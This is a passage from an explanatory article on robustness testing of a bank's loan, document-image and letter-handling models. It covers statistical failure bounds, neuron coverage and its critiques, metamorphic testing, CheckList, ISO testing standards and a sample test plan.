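Suppose the new classifier makes no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen blurred photographs. If its true failure rate on such photographs is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. At p = 1%, that chance is 4.9%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. If there are no failures on n inputs, the upper limit is about 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% needs about 3,000 photographs. A single failure in 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%.

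The photographs must be separate random cases. If the tester makes 300 letters by rewriting 30 in ten ways each, and the model tends to handle all versions of a letter alike, the evidence is closer to what 30 separate letters would give, and the limit is closer to 10%.

The limit applies only to the kind of input in the sample. A model with no failures on a sample of blurred photographs may still fail on dim ones. A sample can also miss failures on groups that are rare within it. If only three of 300 letters are in Polish, a model that fails on 60% of Polish letters still has a 6% chance of handling all three correctly.

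The limit also doesn't apply to someone who is looking for a failure. If one change in 1,000 fools the model, a random test of 300 changes will probably find nothing, but an attacker who tries 1,000 independent changes has a 63% chance of success.

### Methods proposed for every kind of model

Software testers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's instructions that their tests run. A few inputs may run all of a neural network's code, so code coverage reveals little about what the network has learned. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage instead. The tester scales each neuron's output to between 0 and 1, then calculates the share of neurons that exceed a chosen threshold on at least one test input. On 10,000 handwritten digits, three networks had neuron coverage of 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6%, which suggested that even a large test set left parts of a network unused.

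The threshold greatly affects neuron coverage. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons in which coverage is 67% at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75. The researchers modified two adversarial attacks to raise coverage as well as fool the model, and used them to make 2,095 test suites of 100 images each. Of 64 correlations between coverage and the share of images that fooled the model, only two were strong and positive, while 33 were negative. As the researchers gave coverage more weight, average attack success fell from 65% to 35%.

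Part of that fall is unsurprising, because the attack had to pursue a second goal. The researchers warn against making neuron coverage the aim when generating tests, though they don't call it useless. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the adversarial search probably found the faults that earlier studies had credited to high coverage.

Neural Coverage, a newer measure, is based on how widely neurons' outputs vary. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues show that it can fall when a tester adds tests. If two inputs give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding inputs with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The measure's designers avoid this by ignoring inputs that lower the value, but then the order of the tests matters. Running the same images in 20 random orders changed the total by up to 10.42%.

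Neuron coverage can't be measured for XGBoost, which has no neurons. A tester could measure the share of tree leaves that the test rows reach, but the result wouldn't be comparable with neuron coverage. Reaching a leaf also doesn't show that its prediction is right. The bank therefore can't use coverage to compare its three models, and shouldn't accept high coverage as evidence of robustness for any of them.

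Tests of relations between answers apply more widely. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes this method, known as metamorphic testing, as a way to check several related runs when nobody knows the right answer to each. The tester states a relation between inputs and the relation that should then hold between outputs. Here is one for each of the bank's models:

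- If an applicant's income rises and nothing else changes except the columns calculated from it, the predicted risk should not rise.
- If a photograph is slightly darker, the document type should stay the same.
- If a customer disputes two valid fees instead of one, the proposed refund should not be smaller.

The procedure is the same for all three kinds of model, but someone who knows the task has to write the relations. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 relations from 44 papers and tried 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. Across about 561,000 runs, the models broke the expected relation 18% of the time. The researchers checked 937 of these cases by hand and found that only about 60% were real errors. Most of the false alarms occurred because it is hard to change a text without changing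 its meaning.

The relations still caught 11% of the failures that tests with labelled answers missed. How well they worked varied with the relation and the task, but little between the three language models. Relations that worked well on one model are therefore a sensible starting point for another, at least on the same task. All three models are old, so the failure rate may not hold for current ones.

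A model can satisfy a relation and still be wrong. For example, a model that proposes a £10 refund for every letter will pass every test in which the answer should stay the same, and also the test with two fees. So the bank needs some cases with known answers and some relations that require the output to change.

CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced for language software in 2020, combines these kinds of test. The tester lists abilities that the task needs, such as understanding negation or ignoring typing errors, then tests them with simple cases that have known answers, changes that shouldn't affect the answer, and changes that should move it in a known direction. The list of abilities is easy to adapt to loans or photographs, but the sentence templates are not. Golsefid points out that CheckList's tests of unchanged answers are pass or fail, so they don't show how much damage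 a model can tolerate. Testing each change at several strengths would fix this.

### What the official standards cover

Testing standards only partly distinguish between kinds of model. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 (ISO, 2020) puts neuron coverage in a separate chapter on neural networks. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO, 2023) covers mathematical proofs of robustness, also for neural networks only. The draft ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 covers statistical tests of neural networks, whether they take text, images or tables. The bank's XGBoost model is not a neural network, so it falls outside the draft's scope, although much of the draft's advice on thresholds and test data would still apply.

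The draft's short passage on measuring adversarial robustness names two gradient-based attacks, the Fast Gradient Sign Method and PGD. It doesn't mention gradient-free search or uninformative gradients, so a tester could follow it and still report a fragile network as robust. ISO had closed voting on the draft by June 2026 but had not published a final standard.

ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, a separate specification for systems that turn a text prompt into text, was also still in development then. For financial firms, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has published a more specific guide, *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* (2025). It suggests test methods and tools, and is meant to help banks and insurers across the EU apply its AI law.

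### The bank's three models

The bank could plan its tests like this:

| Step | XGBoost loan model | Document classifier | Language model for letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure that matters | A bad loan passes after the applicant adjusts the form | The wrong document type, with no warning | An unjustified refund, or refusal of a justified one |
| Limit set in advance | At most 100 of 1,000 flagged defaulters pass | At most 2% for each kind of damage | At most 5% of letters in each half of a pair |
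| Changes | Amount and term, with the instalment recomputed | Blur, dim light, compression, rotation, faint noise | Paraphrases, typing errors, impossible dates, scans instead of text |
| Search | MOEVA, plus rows built against several neural networks | All corruptions, then gradient-based and gradient-free attacks | Fixed edits, then a search over prompts |
| Model that should fail | XGBoost trained to rely on the loan term | An ordinary network with no training against attacks | The same model with a faulty rule in its system prompt |
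| Repeat after | Retraining or a new column | A new network or new image processing | A developer's update or a new system prompt |

The limits here are only examples, and the bank would have to base its own on the cost of each failure.

Suppose MOEVA gets 60 of the 1,000 flagged defaulters past the loan model, and rows built against neural networks get 90 past it. Each result is within the limit, but if only 30 defaulters are in both groups, 120 different defaulters have got past the model and it fails the test. The bank should also check how many good loans the model declines, since it could meet the limit by declining every loan.

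The classifier might make no errors on 300 blurred photographs and 12 on 300 dim ones. The average failure rate is exactly 2%, but the rate for dim photographs is 4%, so the classifier fails the test for dim photographs. The bank could still use it if the system measures brightness first and prompts for a new photograph when the light is poor. The bank would then have to test whether that check detects the dim photographs that cause errors.

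For the language model, the bank might use 100 pairs of letters, with an impossible date in one letter of each pair. If the model questions 97 of the impossible dates but also objects to 20 of the letters without one, it passes the first half of the test and fails the second. After changing the system prompt to reduce the false objections, the bank should run both halves again on new letters, because the new prompt may work only on the original pairs.
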